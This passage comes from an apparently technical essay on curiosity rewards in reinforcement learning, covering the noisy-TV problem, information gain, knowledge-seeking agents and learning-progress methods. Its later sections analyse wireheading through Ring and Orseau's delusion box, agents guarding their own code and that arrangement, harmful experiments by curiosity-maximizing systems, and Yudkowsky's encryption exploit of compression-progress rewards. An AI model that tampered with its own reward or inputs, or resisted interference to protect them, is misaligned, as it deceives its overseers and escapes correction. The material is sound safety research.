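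*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes a similar problem with an action that fires a weapon and compares it to the television. The paper's method rewards an observation only if it is many steps away from those in memory. The view after a shot is one step from the view before it, so the agent gets no reward for it. By the same reasoning, the agent would get no reward for changing channels on a television whose channels are all one button press apart.

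### Noise from the agent and from others

Randomness in the agent's own controls can cause the same problem as a noisy television. In the Atari experiments with RND, the games sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of taking the one it had just chosen, a standard way to stop agents from memorizing a sequence of moves. For comparison, Burda and colleagues replaced RND's bonus with one for errors in predicting the next observation and kept the rest of the method the same. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the resulting agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary, it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across, so the prediction error stayed high. It scored 400, compared with 8,152 for RND and 2,497 for an agent with no bonus. The large-scale study, published two months earlier, had not found this problem in its games.

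An agent's own random choices can have the same effect as a noisy TV. Suppose each button always lights a lamp of the same color. A model can predict the lamp perfectly if it knows which button the agent pressed, but not if it lacks that information or must predict several steps ahead. If the agent presses the red button with probability p, the model's expected squared error in predicting the red lamp is at least p(1 − p). This minimum is highest at p = ½, so rewarding surprise can reward the agent for acting randomly.

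Other agents are also hard to predict, some because opponents could exploit them if they were predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability can't be exploited. If each move has its own feature, as the channels did, the average squared error against this player never falls below about 0.67. An opponent who adapts to the agent's predictions can keep the error high even without acting randomly.

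### Dancing with skulls

Once the RND agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behavior in *Pitfall!*.

Their tentative explanation is that dangerous states are hard to reach, so the agent's past experience contains few of them and f̂ predicts them poorly. This fits the bonus recorded during one episode, which often spiked when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. If the explanation is right, removing noise from the reward wouldn't stop the behavior. Rewards for even coverage have the same problem.

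The treatment of death may contribute. Burda and colleagues let the curiosity reward continue after a game over, because they found that agents explored more that way. Dying then only returns the agent to the start. In the large-scale study, this was usually enough to keep agents alive, since they could already predict the start well. In *Breakout*, the agent avoided losing because a new game brings back the familiar wall of bricks. But if dying led somewhere new, the same reward would favor it.

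### Hooked on noise

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) demonstrates the noisy TV problem using idealized agents that run in a web browser. Each agent assigns a probability w to every environment in a set of hypotheses, updates these probabilities after each observation, and plans by simulating possible futures. It computes the probability ξ(e) of an observation e by averaging the environments' predictions, weighted by w. The Shannon agent's reward is −log ξ(e), the surprise, and the Square agent's is −ξ(e). Both are called entropy-seeking. The Kullback–Leibler agent's reward is its information gain, the amount by which the observation reduces the entropy of its beliefs.

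Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trace the difference to the formula for ξ(e):

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

where ν(e) is the probability of the observation under hypothesis ν. An observation can be improbable because the agent doubts the hypotheses that predict it, or because the hypotheses themselves contain noise. For the Shannon agent, the expected reward is exactly the expected information gain plus the expected noise. The biased coin from the earlier example therefore keeps paying the Shannon agent after it has learned the bias, while the information-gain agent has no reason to stay.

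For the demonstration "Hooked on Noise", Aslanides placed a noisy tile next to the agent's starting point in a 10 × 10 maze. The tile shows random observations from a set so large that each one is less probable than anything the agent expects to find by exploring. The Shannon and Square agents stayed at the tile and stopped exploring, while the information-gain agent explored normally.

Aslanides designed this maze as a trap, so it doesn't show how common such traps are. Another test had no noisy tile, only a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. When the agents started out uncertain about the whole layout, the information-gain agent visited an average of 98.8% of the reachable tiles in 200 steps, the Square agent 86.9% and the Shannon agent 72.7%. When the agents already knew everything except the dispenser's location, the figures were 77.2%, 66.2% and 65.9%, and they varied widely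 between runs.

### Subtracting the noise

If an agent could estimate the noise, it could subtract it from the error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2022, which Hou and colleagues summarize as

r = ‖ s′ − f(s, a) ‖² − λ Σ(s, a)

where Σ(s, a) is a learned estimate of the variance. If the estimate is correct and λ = 1, the average reward is the ignorance term alone. With λ = 0.9, a tenth of the noise remains in the reward forever, so a sufficiently noisy television can still trap the agent. With λ above 1, the agent avoids noisy places even when it could learn something there.

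Estimating a variance takes a lot of data. With n samples of Gaussian noise, the typical relative error of the estimate is √(2/n), which is 20% for 50 samples, 5% for 800 and 1% for 20,000. If the true variance is 100, an error of 1% still changes the reward by 1. Hou and colleagues object that methods of this kind need so much data that noise dominates early exploration.

If the variance estimate is too low, the agent keeps returning to the noise and collects the data that corrects the estimate, but if it is too high, the agent stays away and may never correct it. Basing the estimate on the size of past errors can also cause a difficult but learnable process to be treated as noise, because it too produces large errors early in training. If the estimate adjusts faster than the predictions improve, the reward disappears before the agent has learned anything.

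### Surprise against random exploration

Bhaskara and Wang's Curiosity-Critic also subtracts a baseline from the world model's error. A second network, the critic, estimates what that error will be once training is complete. After each world model update, the critic trains on the error that remains for the observation used in the update. The reward is the error before the update minus the critic's estimate.

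They tested it on a 30 × 30 grid where each cell shows 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell always shows the same pattern. In the right half, every visit produces a new random pattern. The agent starts in the right half, next to the border, and takes 35,000 steps. The measure of success is the world model's average error on the 450 learnable cells, where lower is better. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations for the error:

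| Reward | Final error | Time in the learnable half, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.348 ± 0.377 | 42.6% |
| Raw prediction error | 7.114 ± 0.147 | about 0% |
| Drop in error after one update | 2.939 ± 0.398 | 32.2% |
| Count bonus, 1/√N | 5.588 ± 0.794 | 58.7% |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.220 ± 0.109 | 52.8% |
| RND, given the pixels | 6.842 ± 0.212 | 1.3% |
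| Critic as a lookup table | 1.912 ± 0.070 | 32.0% |
| Critic as a neural network | 1.858 ± 0.080 | 70.9% |
| True noise level subtracted | 1.736 ± 0.063 | 95.3% |

The agent rewarded for raw surprise did far worse than one that moved at random. A model that guesses 0.5 for every pixel has an error of 7.07, so the surprise-driven agent learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. It had stopped visiting that half by step 15,000. RND failed in much the same way when it received the pixels, because the random half kept producing new images. It worked much better when it received only the agent's position, which made it similar to a count bonus.

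Random exploration has an advantage on this grid, as Bhaskara and Wang point out, because there are no obstacles and the learnable half is one step away. In a maze, a random walk might rarely get there. They attribute the count bonus's poor result to the time it keeps spending in the noisy half, but the random explorer spent more time there and finished with less than half the error. The lookup-table critic also did well despite spending only 32% of its late steps in the learnable half, so the time spent in each half can't be the whole explanation.

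The noise on this grid is also unusually easy to subtract. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by exactly 0.5 whether a pixel is black or white, so the total error at a noisy cell is 7.07 on every visit. The critic came within 5% of this value by step 400. With most noise, the error would vary between visits. Bhaskara and Wang set negative rewards to zero, so smaller errors would not cancel the rewards from larger ones. If a cell showed a single number with bell-shaped noise, even a perfect critic would leave about 30% of the average error as a permanent reward. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method in larger environments such as Atari games.

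### Rewarding disagreement

Instead of estimating the noise, an agent can estimate its ignorance directly. In a 2019 method by Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, the agent trains several models and earns the variance of their predictions:

r = Varᵢ [ fᵢ(s, a) ]

This formula doesn't include the actual outcome, so noise affects the reward only through what the models have learned. If each model estimates the chance of heads from its own random resample of the n tosses so far, the variance of their estimates is about 0.25/n, the same as the average ignorance in the coin example. This variance goes to zero as the models converge on the same answer.

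How long the agent keeps watching depends on how noisy the television is. For a variance of 100, the disagreement is about 100/n after n visits, so an agent that could get a reward of 0.1 elsewhere leaves after roughly 1,000 visits. Noise subtraction would need about two million samples to reduce the error in its variance estimate to 0.1. The disagreement figures assume that the models differ only because of their resampled data, which is rarely true of neural networks. Training several models also takes more compute, and Bhaskara and Wang left ensembles out of their comparison because they wanted to test rewards that need only one world model.

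Disagreement can also be too low. If all the models learn from the same tosses without resampling, they agree completely after a single toss, even though their shared estimate, either 0 or 1, is badly wrong. Models with similar architectures can make the same mistake about something new. If they all predict that an untried door is locked because every other door was, the agent gets no reward for trying it.

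Static can instead keep the models disagreeing until they learn to ignore the screen. Each frame is new to them, so if they receive the current frame as input, they may extrapolate from it differently, even though no frame helps to predict the next one.

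## Rewarding information gain and learning progress

An agent with explicit beliefs about its environment can measure its ignorance by how much each observation changes those beliefs, without training and comparing several models. Rewarding this change, called information gain, removes the incentive to seek out pure noise. It doesn't make exploration safe, because an experiment that teaches the agent a great deal can also destroy the agent or parts of its environment.

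### Tossing a familiar and an unfamiliar coin

Information gain is the divergence D(beliefs after ‖ beliefs before). To get the new beliefs, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the observation's probability under that hypothesis, then divides by the average of that probability over all hypotheses.

An agent that is certain a coin is fair has only one hypothesis, which gives heads a probability of ½. The average probability across its hypotheses is therefore also ½, so the update multiplies the hypothesis's weight by ½ ÷ ½ = 1, leaving it unchanged. Every toss carries 1 bit of surprise but no information gain.

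Suppose instead that the agent considers every chance of heads θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average chance of heads is again ½, so after one head the density of its beliefs goes from 1 to θ ÷ ½ = 2θ. The information gain is

∫ 2θ log₂(2θ) dθ = 0.28 bits.

Later tosses change the beliefs less. If half of the tosses so far came up heads, the next one brings:

| Tosses so far | Surprise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
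|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0070 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0007 |

The expected gain from the nth toss is roughly proportional to 1/n. On average, the first 100 tosses yield 2.7 bits in total and the first 1,000 yield 4.4. If the agent has a finite list of hypotheses, the expected total cannot exceed the entropy of its initial beliefs, so an agent that starts with 1,000 equally likely hypotheses can expect to gain at most 10 bits.

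Aslanides and colleagues define information gain slightly differently, as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The two definitions can give different values for a single observation. With the coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, an agent that has seen one head is 90% sure that the coin favors heads. If the next toss is tails, the agent is back to 50%. The divergence is 0.74 bits, but the entropy has risen by 0.53 bits, so the toss is rewarded under the first definition and penalized under the second. Both definitions give 0.21 bits when averaged over the outcomes the agent expects, so an agent that plans with its own beliefs behaves the same way under either.

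How the designer divides the possibilities into hypotheses matters more, because information gain measures only what the agent learns about which hypothesis is true. Suppose a coin lies under a cup. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, looking under the cup yields 1 bit. If the only hypothesis is "the coin is heads or tails at random", looking yields nothing, even though the agent makes the same predictions in both cases.

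### Two knowledge-seeking agents

AIXI is an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and plans to maximize expected reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaced the reward with the goal of exploring the world, so the agent needs no teacher to provide rewards. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proposed a version for worlds that contain randomness.

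Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write the two goals side by side. As before, w(ν) is the agent's belief in environment ν and ξ(e) is the weighted average of the probabilities ν(e), but e now covers everything the agent might observe up to the end of its planning period. In simplified notation, the 2011 agent maximizes the entropy of its future observations,

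−Σ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e),

and the 2013 agent maximizes its expected information gain,

Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) log₂ [ ν(e) / ξ(e) ].

These are the goals of the Shannon and Kullback–Leibler agents in the noisy-tile maze, and they differ only by the noise. In a deterministic environment, every ν(e) is 0 or 1, so there is no noise and the two goals are the same. In a random environment, they can lead to different choices. Suppose one button flashes a light that the agent knows is equally likely to be red or green, and another shows whether a safe is locked, which the agent thinks is 90% likely. The entropy-seeking agent values the light at 1 bit and the safe at 0.47 bits, so it presses the light button every time. The information-seeking agent values the light at zero and checks the safe.

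In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau acknowledged that the 2011 agent may stare at a detuned television forever. He expected the new agent to move between sources of information instead of fixing on one. The coin table suggests why, since the gains from tossing one unfamiliar coin shrink until a different coin offers more information.

Orseau proved that the 2011 agent is strongly asymptotically optimal under certain rules for how far ahead it plans, meaning that the value of its policy converges to the best achievable value. According to Leike and Hutter, this result covers all deterministic computable environments, and the 2013 agent is also strongly asymptotically optimal in them. Orseau and colleagues also proved that the 2013 agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, including in random environments. AIXI generally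 learns only what its own behavior leads to, so it may never find out what an untried action would have done.

These agents are mathematical ideals, but Leike and Hutter show that a computer can approximate nearly optimal versions of both. The computer's answers eventually settle on the right one, though it can't tell when they have. Leike and Hutter also found a failure in the entropy-seeking agent that isn't caused by noise. It can occur when an environment may end. For example, action α reveals which of two environments is real, but works only 10% of the time, and the environment ends otherwise. Action β shows the same symbol in both environments and works 50% of the time. If the agent leaves the chance of ending out of its sum without rescaling the other probabilities, it scores α at 0.43 bits and β at 0.5, so it chooses β and learns nothing about which environment is real. Rescaling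 the probabilities to add up to one fixes the error.

### Known traps and unknown dangers

Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Orseau explained to MIRI that predicting everything correctly would be a bad substitute goal, because an agent could achieve it by jumping into a pit where every observation is the same. An information-seeking agent gives such a jump no value, since it would learn nothing in the pit.

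*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies reward-seeking agents that are guaranteed, in every computable environment, to eventually do as well as possible from wherever they are. An agent that has fallen into a pit can still meet this guarantee by eventually doing as well as possible inside the pit. The paper assumes that the real environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. It proves that, for any event, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent loses the ability to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated.

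The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything. Suppose the agent keeps walking past a red switch but stops pressing it after the tenth time. Another computable environment could match the real one until the eleventh press, then give the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it would ignore the switch there too and pass up the maximum reward every time it walked by, which breaks the guarantee. The agent must therefore keep pressing the switch forever. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving is 37% after 100 presses and 0.004% after 1,000. A weaker guarantee, which requires good performance only on average over time, leads to the same conclusion for dangers that come up regularly.

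The two results are compatible because the 2013 agent avoids only the traps it expects. Suppose it thinks a door has a probability q of leading to a trap and otherwise leads to an empty closet, and it still expects to learn K bits elsewhere. Opening the door tells the agent which it is, a gain of H(q), but costs it the K bits with probability q. Opening the door is therefore better than never opening it if

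H(q) > qK.

If the agent is sure that the door leads to a trap, H(q) is zero and it stays out as long as anything else remains to be learned. If q is 1%, H(q) is 0.081 bits, and the door becomes worth opening once K falls below 8.1 bits. An agent that can wait would study everything else first and then open the door. An agent that avoids known traps can therefore still take a deadly risk to resolve uncertainty, and it becomes more willing to do so as it runs out of safer things to study.

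Two of the agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss, BayesExp and Inq, seek both information and reward. BayesExp explores for a stretch whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls toward zero over time, so even a tiny doubt eventually justifies an experiment. Inq explores with a probability that depends on the expected gain. Both are guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal, so both end up destroyed or incapacitated.

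An agent that maximizes expected reward under its own beliefs, as AIXI does, can stop exploring. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 either gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent starts with a probability of ½ that action 1 will never give a reward, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying action 1 at the start is worth at least 0.59 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent first tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability that action 1 will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying. It may miss the better action forever, so AIXI is not guaranteed to end up acting optimally. Cohen and colleagues consider this behavior reasonable.

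Cohen and colleagues' own proposal, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a human. The more information the agent expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next actions. They prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that it asks for help less and less. In a small simulated environment with traps, it outperformed both a weak mentor and existing agents with the stronger guarantee. Because the mentor decides which risks to take while exploring, the method is only as safe as the mentor. The agent is also not guaranteed to find the best policy if the mentor never shows it how to get there.

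### Learning Progress Monitoring

Computing information gain exactly requires a probability for every possible model of the environment, which is impractical for large neural networks. Learning progress is a surrogate that requires less computation. The agent keeps one model and receives a reward when the model's predictions improve.

Hou and colleagues do this with two networks in an algorithm called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation o and the action a. An error model predicts how wrong the previous version of the dynamics model would have been. Let ε be the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error on the observation that actually follows, and g(o, a) the error model's output. The reward is

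r = g(o, a) − ε.

After each action, the agent computes the error ε and stores the transition in one memory and ε in a separate fixed-size queue. It receives no intrinsic reward until the queue is full. Every N steps, the agent trains the dynamics model on the stored transitions and the error model on the stored errors. Those errors come from before the latest update, so the error model always describes the previous version of the dynamics model.

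If the reward is the decrease in the log of the squared error, an update that cuts the squared error in a room from 0.4 to 0.2 gives a reward of ln 0.4 − ln 0.2 = 0.69. On a screen of static, the error varies from frame to frame, but once the model's predictions are as accurate as they can be, updates no longer change the average error, so positive and negative rewards cancel.

Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the proportion by which the error falls, not on whether the improvement matters. A fall from 0.000004 to 0.000002 also gives a reward of 0.69. The agent's error on the deterministic machine from the previous section halves with every look, so the agent would receive 0.69 each time for as long as the halving continued, instead of at most 2 in total.

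Hou and colleagues relate the reward to information gain by a theorem. They assume that the log-probability of the data under a model equals −c times the logarithm of its mean squared error, plus a constant, with c > 0. They also assume that the current model fits the data at least as well as the models the agent now believes in do on average. Then

r ≥ information gain / c.

The reward is zero if the information gain is zero. The converse holds if different errors always give the data different probabilities.

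The inequality does not imply that a higher reward means a higher information gain, although Hou and colleagues call the reward a "monotone indicator" of it. The reward multiplied by c is only an upper bound on the gain and can be far above it. Suppose the agent has two candidate models and gives one of them a probability of 99%. The data fit that model well, and their log-probability under the other model is 1,000 lower. The reward compares the best fit with the average fit under the old beliefs, so it is 0.01 × 1,000 / c = 10/c. The information gain is only 0.01 nats, because the agent already believed the right model. If the two models instead start out equally likely and the log-probabilities differ by 2, the reward is 1/c and the gain is 0.33 nats. The reward is ten times lower than in the first case, but the gain is about thirty times higher.

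The theorem's proof also doesn't match the algorithm. It averages the old error over all the models the agent previously considered possible, while LPM has a single old model and averages over recent observations.

### Mazes, games and lava

LPM worked as intended in a test with images of handwritten digits. One image was always followed by the same image, and another by a random one. LPM's reward for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The noise-subtracting method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps and gave more reward to the random images until then. EDT, a recent method that rewards distance from remembered states, gave them more reward throughout the test.

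Hou and colleagues then ran agents without any task reward in a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 positions. In one version, a wall showed static, and in another, a random photograph replaced the agent's view when it stood still. LPM visited the most positions in both, 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs. Without noise, EDT visited the most, 1,276. LPM averaged 1,348 overall, 7.6% more than the next method. This average implies that LPM visited about 1,269 positions without noise, fewer than with it. Since noise should not help, differences of around a hundred positions may partly reflect chance.

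A test with a car in a valley shows what robustness can cost. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and produced random readings. The table shows the share of 100 regions that each method visited, with standard deviations over five runs:

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 ± 9.1% | 67.0 ± 14.6% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2 ± 2.0% | 61.0 ± 5.0% |
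| EDT | 82.2 ± 13.6% | 53.5 ± 10.5% |
| RND | 45.5 ± 14.5% | 28.0 ± 10.1% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0 ± 12.3% | 13.2 ± 4.6% |
| Action-predicting features | 90.9 ± 5.1% | 12.8 ± 3.2% |

LPM's performance dropped the least when noise was added, but without noise it was well behind the best methods. In the noisy version, its lead over disagreement was smaller than the spread between its own runs.

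Hou and colleagues tested LPM on three Atari games, each with and without random photographs added as noise. LPM had the highest score in four of the six cases, and noise never lowered its score by more than 5%. The best method on ordinary *Space Invaders* lost its entire score with the noise. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. LPM's reward had faded by then and rose sharply when the agent entered a new region.

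Some measures of progress do worse than this. On Bhaskara and Wang's grid, for example, the drop in error after one update did worse. Learning progress also doesn't protect an agent from danger. In a grid world with deadly lava, LPM reached the goal about as often as the agent with action-predicting features, which is rewarded for plain surprise. Both did much better than the other methods, but an agent in a game can start again after it dies.

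### Curiosity as a final goal

In all these experiments, curiosity is a means of exploring, but some people have proposed it as the main value of a highly capable AI system. When Elon Musk presented his company xAI, he claimed that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He reasoned that a system trying to understand the universe would find humanity more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes this argument and disputes it. Schmidhuber, who proposed the prediction-error reward in 1991, has argued, like Musk, that curious machines would want to protect life, at least as long as they don't fully understand it.

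A reward is easy to fake, but Orseau told MIRI that knowledge is not, because an agent that plants information in its surroundings already knows what it planted. Whether this holds in general depends on what the agent can do to its own observations and memory. Another advantage of using knowledge as the goal is that it doesn't require a complete list of human values, which nobody knows how to write.

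Information gain depends only on the agent's beliefs, so it ignores any harm an experiment causes. Suppose an agent can give a patient an established dose of a drug or an untested one, and it thinks the untested dose is equally likely to be harmless or lethal. The agent would learn nothing from the established dose and gain 1 bit from the untested one, whether the patient lives or dies. It prefers the untested dose because the effect is unknown, and a doctor would avoid that dose for the same reason.

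Being interesting also gives humanity little protection. Under information gain, a subject loses value as the agent learns about it, as the unfamiliar coin does, and Schmidhuber concedes this limit in his own qualification. Comparing Earth with Mars also leaves out more important alternatives. A powerful system could use the same land and energy for laboratories, computers or new forms of life, and humanity would have to be more informative than all of those. Even if it were, an agent studying people would have no reason to let them live as they choose, since captivity and controlled trials often yield more information than observation.

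It also matters whether curiosity is a means or an end. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* distinguishes people who value truth because it helps them achieve their goals from those who value it for itself, like a child who loves dinosaurs. If curiosity is a means, the system's other goals determine how it treats people, and "maximally curious" doesn't specify those goals. If it is an end, nothing else counts. In a maze test by Aslanides and colleagues, for example, the information-seeking agent found the reward dispenser early, ignored it and kept exploring. When the dispenser's location was the only thing such an agent didn't know, it wandered at random after finding the dispenser, because every action then had the same value.

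Musk may no longer base the argument on human survival. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic, concludes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk seems less concerned about whether humans survive than about whether AI systems are conscious and intelligent.

A designer could reward information gain but forbid harmful experiments, or subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. Either would handle the example of the untested drug. But the designer would then have to specify what counts as harm and, for a penalty, how many bits to subtract, which brings back the problem of writing down human values.

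## Incentives to manipulate one's own inputs, model or learning

Orseau argued that an agent can't fake knowledge, because it already knows whatever it plants in its surroundings. Other objectives are easier to cheat. An agent may be able to control its sensor readings, keep its predictions trivially correct, or forget things so that it can learn them again. Whether these actions increase the agent's reward depends on the reward formula, and whether the agent takes them depends on how it plans and how developers train it.

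### The delusion box

The delusion box is a hypothetical device that sits between the world and an agent's sensors. At each step, the agent sends it a small program, which turns the world's output into the observation the agent receives. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau use the box to represent any shortcut that gives an agent control over its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward. They ask which of four idealized agents, all based on AIXI, would use it.

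The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. The expected average reward is at least P if it uses the box and at most P·r̄ + (1 − P) if it doesn't, even if a world without a box always gave the maximum reward. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is 67% for r̄ = 0.5. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become that sure.

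The goal-seeking agent gets a single reward when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the reward. If the box can produce those observations in three steps and actually reaching the goal takes ten, the agent prefers the box whenever the probability P that the box works exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. The prediction-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 for every correct prediction, so it programs the box to show a sequence it can predict perfectly.

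The knowledge-seeking agent tries to make observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can. Because it knows which program it gave the box, it can learn little from the output except that the box exists, and the box hides the rest of the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently, though it may occasionally experiment with it.

They present these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. The statement about the knowledge-seeker strictly applies only to a version that knows the true environment when it plans, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. This knowledge-seeker is also the entropy-seeking agent of 2011, so a box containing a source of real randomness should attract it, just as a television showing static does.

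The results change when the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau examine a special case in which the code is either the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and gets no reward. The reward-seeking agent can collect a reward of 1 per step for as long as its code survives, so when fully informed it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It needs to replace only the reward number and can watch the rest of its observations for threats. The prediction-seeking agent has to replace everything it sees. Watching for danger would bring in observations it can't predict, but staying blind could lead to the loss of its code. The goal-seeking agent might first find a safe place by hiding, removing threats or negotiating before it switches on the box. An agent that deceives itself can still be dangerous to others because it has a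 reason to defend the arrangement.

The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, and Ring and Orseau expect it to become somewhat more timid. But it doesn't turn into a pure survival agent, since an agent with intact code can still run out of surprises.

### Computing utility from a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traces the problem to utility functions defined on observations. He gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight in the kitchen. He cares about their well-being rather than what he sees, so he judges it by his mental model of the house and avoids anything that would make the model wrong. An artificial agent could likewise learn a model of its environment and compute utility from a variable in that model.

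His first example has three hidden bits, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, v takes the previous value of r, and s becomes the exclusive-or of the previous r and v, except that it flips with a probability of 1%. The agent observes s and v, and gets a utility of 1 whenever it guesses r correctly. It can also overwrite its observations. If it leaves them unaltered, it can always guess r correctly, because r equals the value of s it observed one step earlier. If it overwrites them, it has to extrapolate r, and the random flips accumulate. Its guess is then right 96% of the time after seven steps, 72% after 70 steps, and 51% after 350 steps, barely better than chance. The agent foresees this loss, so it leaves its observations alone.

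The remedy has limits, some of which Hibbard states. He argues from two examples and doesn't prove a general result. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model needs no further observations, so using the box no longer puts it at a disadvantage. The designer also has to describe the important variable, such as a particular person's health, well enough for the agent to find it in a model that doesn't exist yet. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that errors in the learned model carry over into the utility.

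Defining utility on the state of the world doesn't prevent manipulation by itself either, because the reading on a reward sensor is part of that state. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs such a utility function, which gives the maximum score to every state in which the agent has clamped its reward at 1. Hibbard's method protects an agent only if the chosen variable lies outside the delusion box. It doesn't protect an agent rewarded for correctly predicting its own observations, because that objective depends on the observations themselves.

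### The dark room

Reversing the sign of the reward for surprise gives log p(s′ ∣ s, a), which reaches its maximum of zero when the next state is fully predictable, as in an empty, unlit room. An agent with this reward can maximize it without a box by going somewhere where nothing changes, like the agent in Orseau's pit.

Critics have raised this dark-room problem mainly against the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things persist by keeping their surprise low. Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, quotes a recent version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which anyone who really wanted to reduce surprise would enter a dark room and never come out.

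Defenders answer that surprise is always relative to a model, and that an animal's model includes expectations about the life it leads. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) score a policy by how closely its likely outcomes match those the animal expects. This is the target-matching objective from the section on coverage, with the animal's expectations as the target, so it adds the entropy of the outcomes to a fixed reward for each outcome. The reward is larger for outcomes the animal expects more. Suppose a creature expects to spend 1% of its time in a dark place and 11% in each of nine others. Staying in the dark scores −4.6 nats, while living as expected scores 0. For a creature that expects to be in the dark 91% of the time, staying there scores −0.09 nats. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment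 systems* makes the same comparison between humans and bats, and Lundh points to animals that live in caves.

The entropy term is essential. Suppose a creature expects to be in the dark room 19% of the time and in each of nine other places 9% of the time. If it minimized only its average surprise, it would stay in the dark room forever, because its surprise there is 1.66 nats per step, compared with 2.41 anywhere else. Adding the entropy term makes it match the whole distribution, so it leaves.

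In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) reply that an agent minimizing its prediction error over the long term will take curious actions that lead it out of dark rooms. Friston and colleagues, quoted by Lundh, say that the first thing anyone does in a dark room is turn on the light, because this resolves uncertainty. This argument holds only while the agent expects to learn something from the room or its surroundings.

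A third reply, from Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark in *Controlled Optimism*, is that some predictions about bodily states have high innate precision, so contrary evidence hardly shifts them. An animal that firmly predicts a full stomach experiences hunger as a persistent error and has to find food. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, call this a bias toward optimism. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, which also defends the theory, rejects the label because an agent that seeks out dark rooms when it expects to be in them would be just as "optimistic". What matters is the content of the model's predictions.

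The defenders' answer protects an artificial agent only if someone specifies its expectations and they stay fixed. Schwartenbeck and colleagues assume that the agent's goals don't depend on its sensory input. If an agent instead learns what to expect from where it has been, each hour in the dark makes darkness more expected, and its reward becomes ln d(s), the same reward for certainty that locked the hallway agent into one room.

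### A million encrypted zeros

Schmidhuber's answer to both the dark room and the noisy television is to reward improvement. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he proposes that an agent store everything it observes, keep looking for shorter programs that reproduce this history, and receive a reward for the bits it saves:

r = C(old program, history) − C(new program, history)

Here C is the number of bits needed to encode the history. Darkness already has a short encoding, and the encoding of static never gets shorter, so neither gives any reward. Discovering Newton's law of gravity gives a large reward, because a few symbols replace long records of falling objects. Schmidhuber thinks the same drive explains art, music and jokes.

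After Schmidhuber presented the idea at a 2009 conference, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such an agent would do better by building devices that encrypt very regular data and then reveal the key. Suppose a device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key, and the decryption program takes 5,000 bits. Apart from the few bits needed to describe a run of zeros, the accounts look like this:

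| Event | Bits with the old program | Bits with the new program | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First encrypted stream arrives | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Its key arrives | 1,000,256 | 5,256 | 995,000 |
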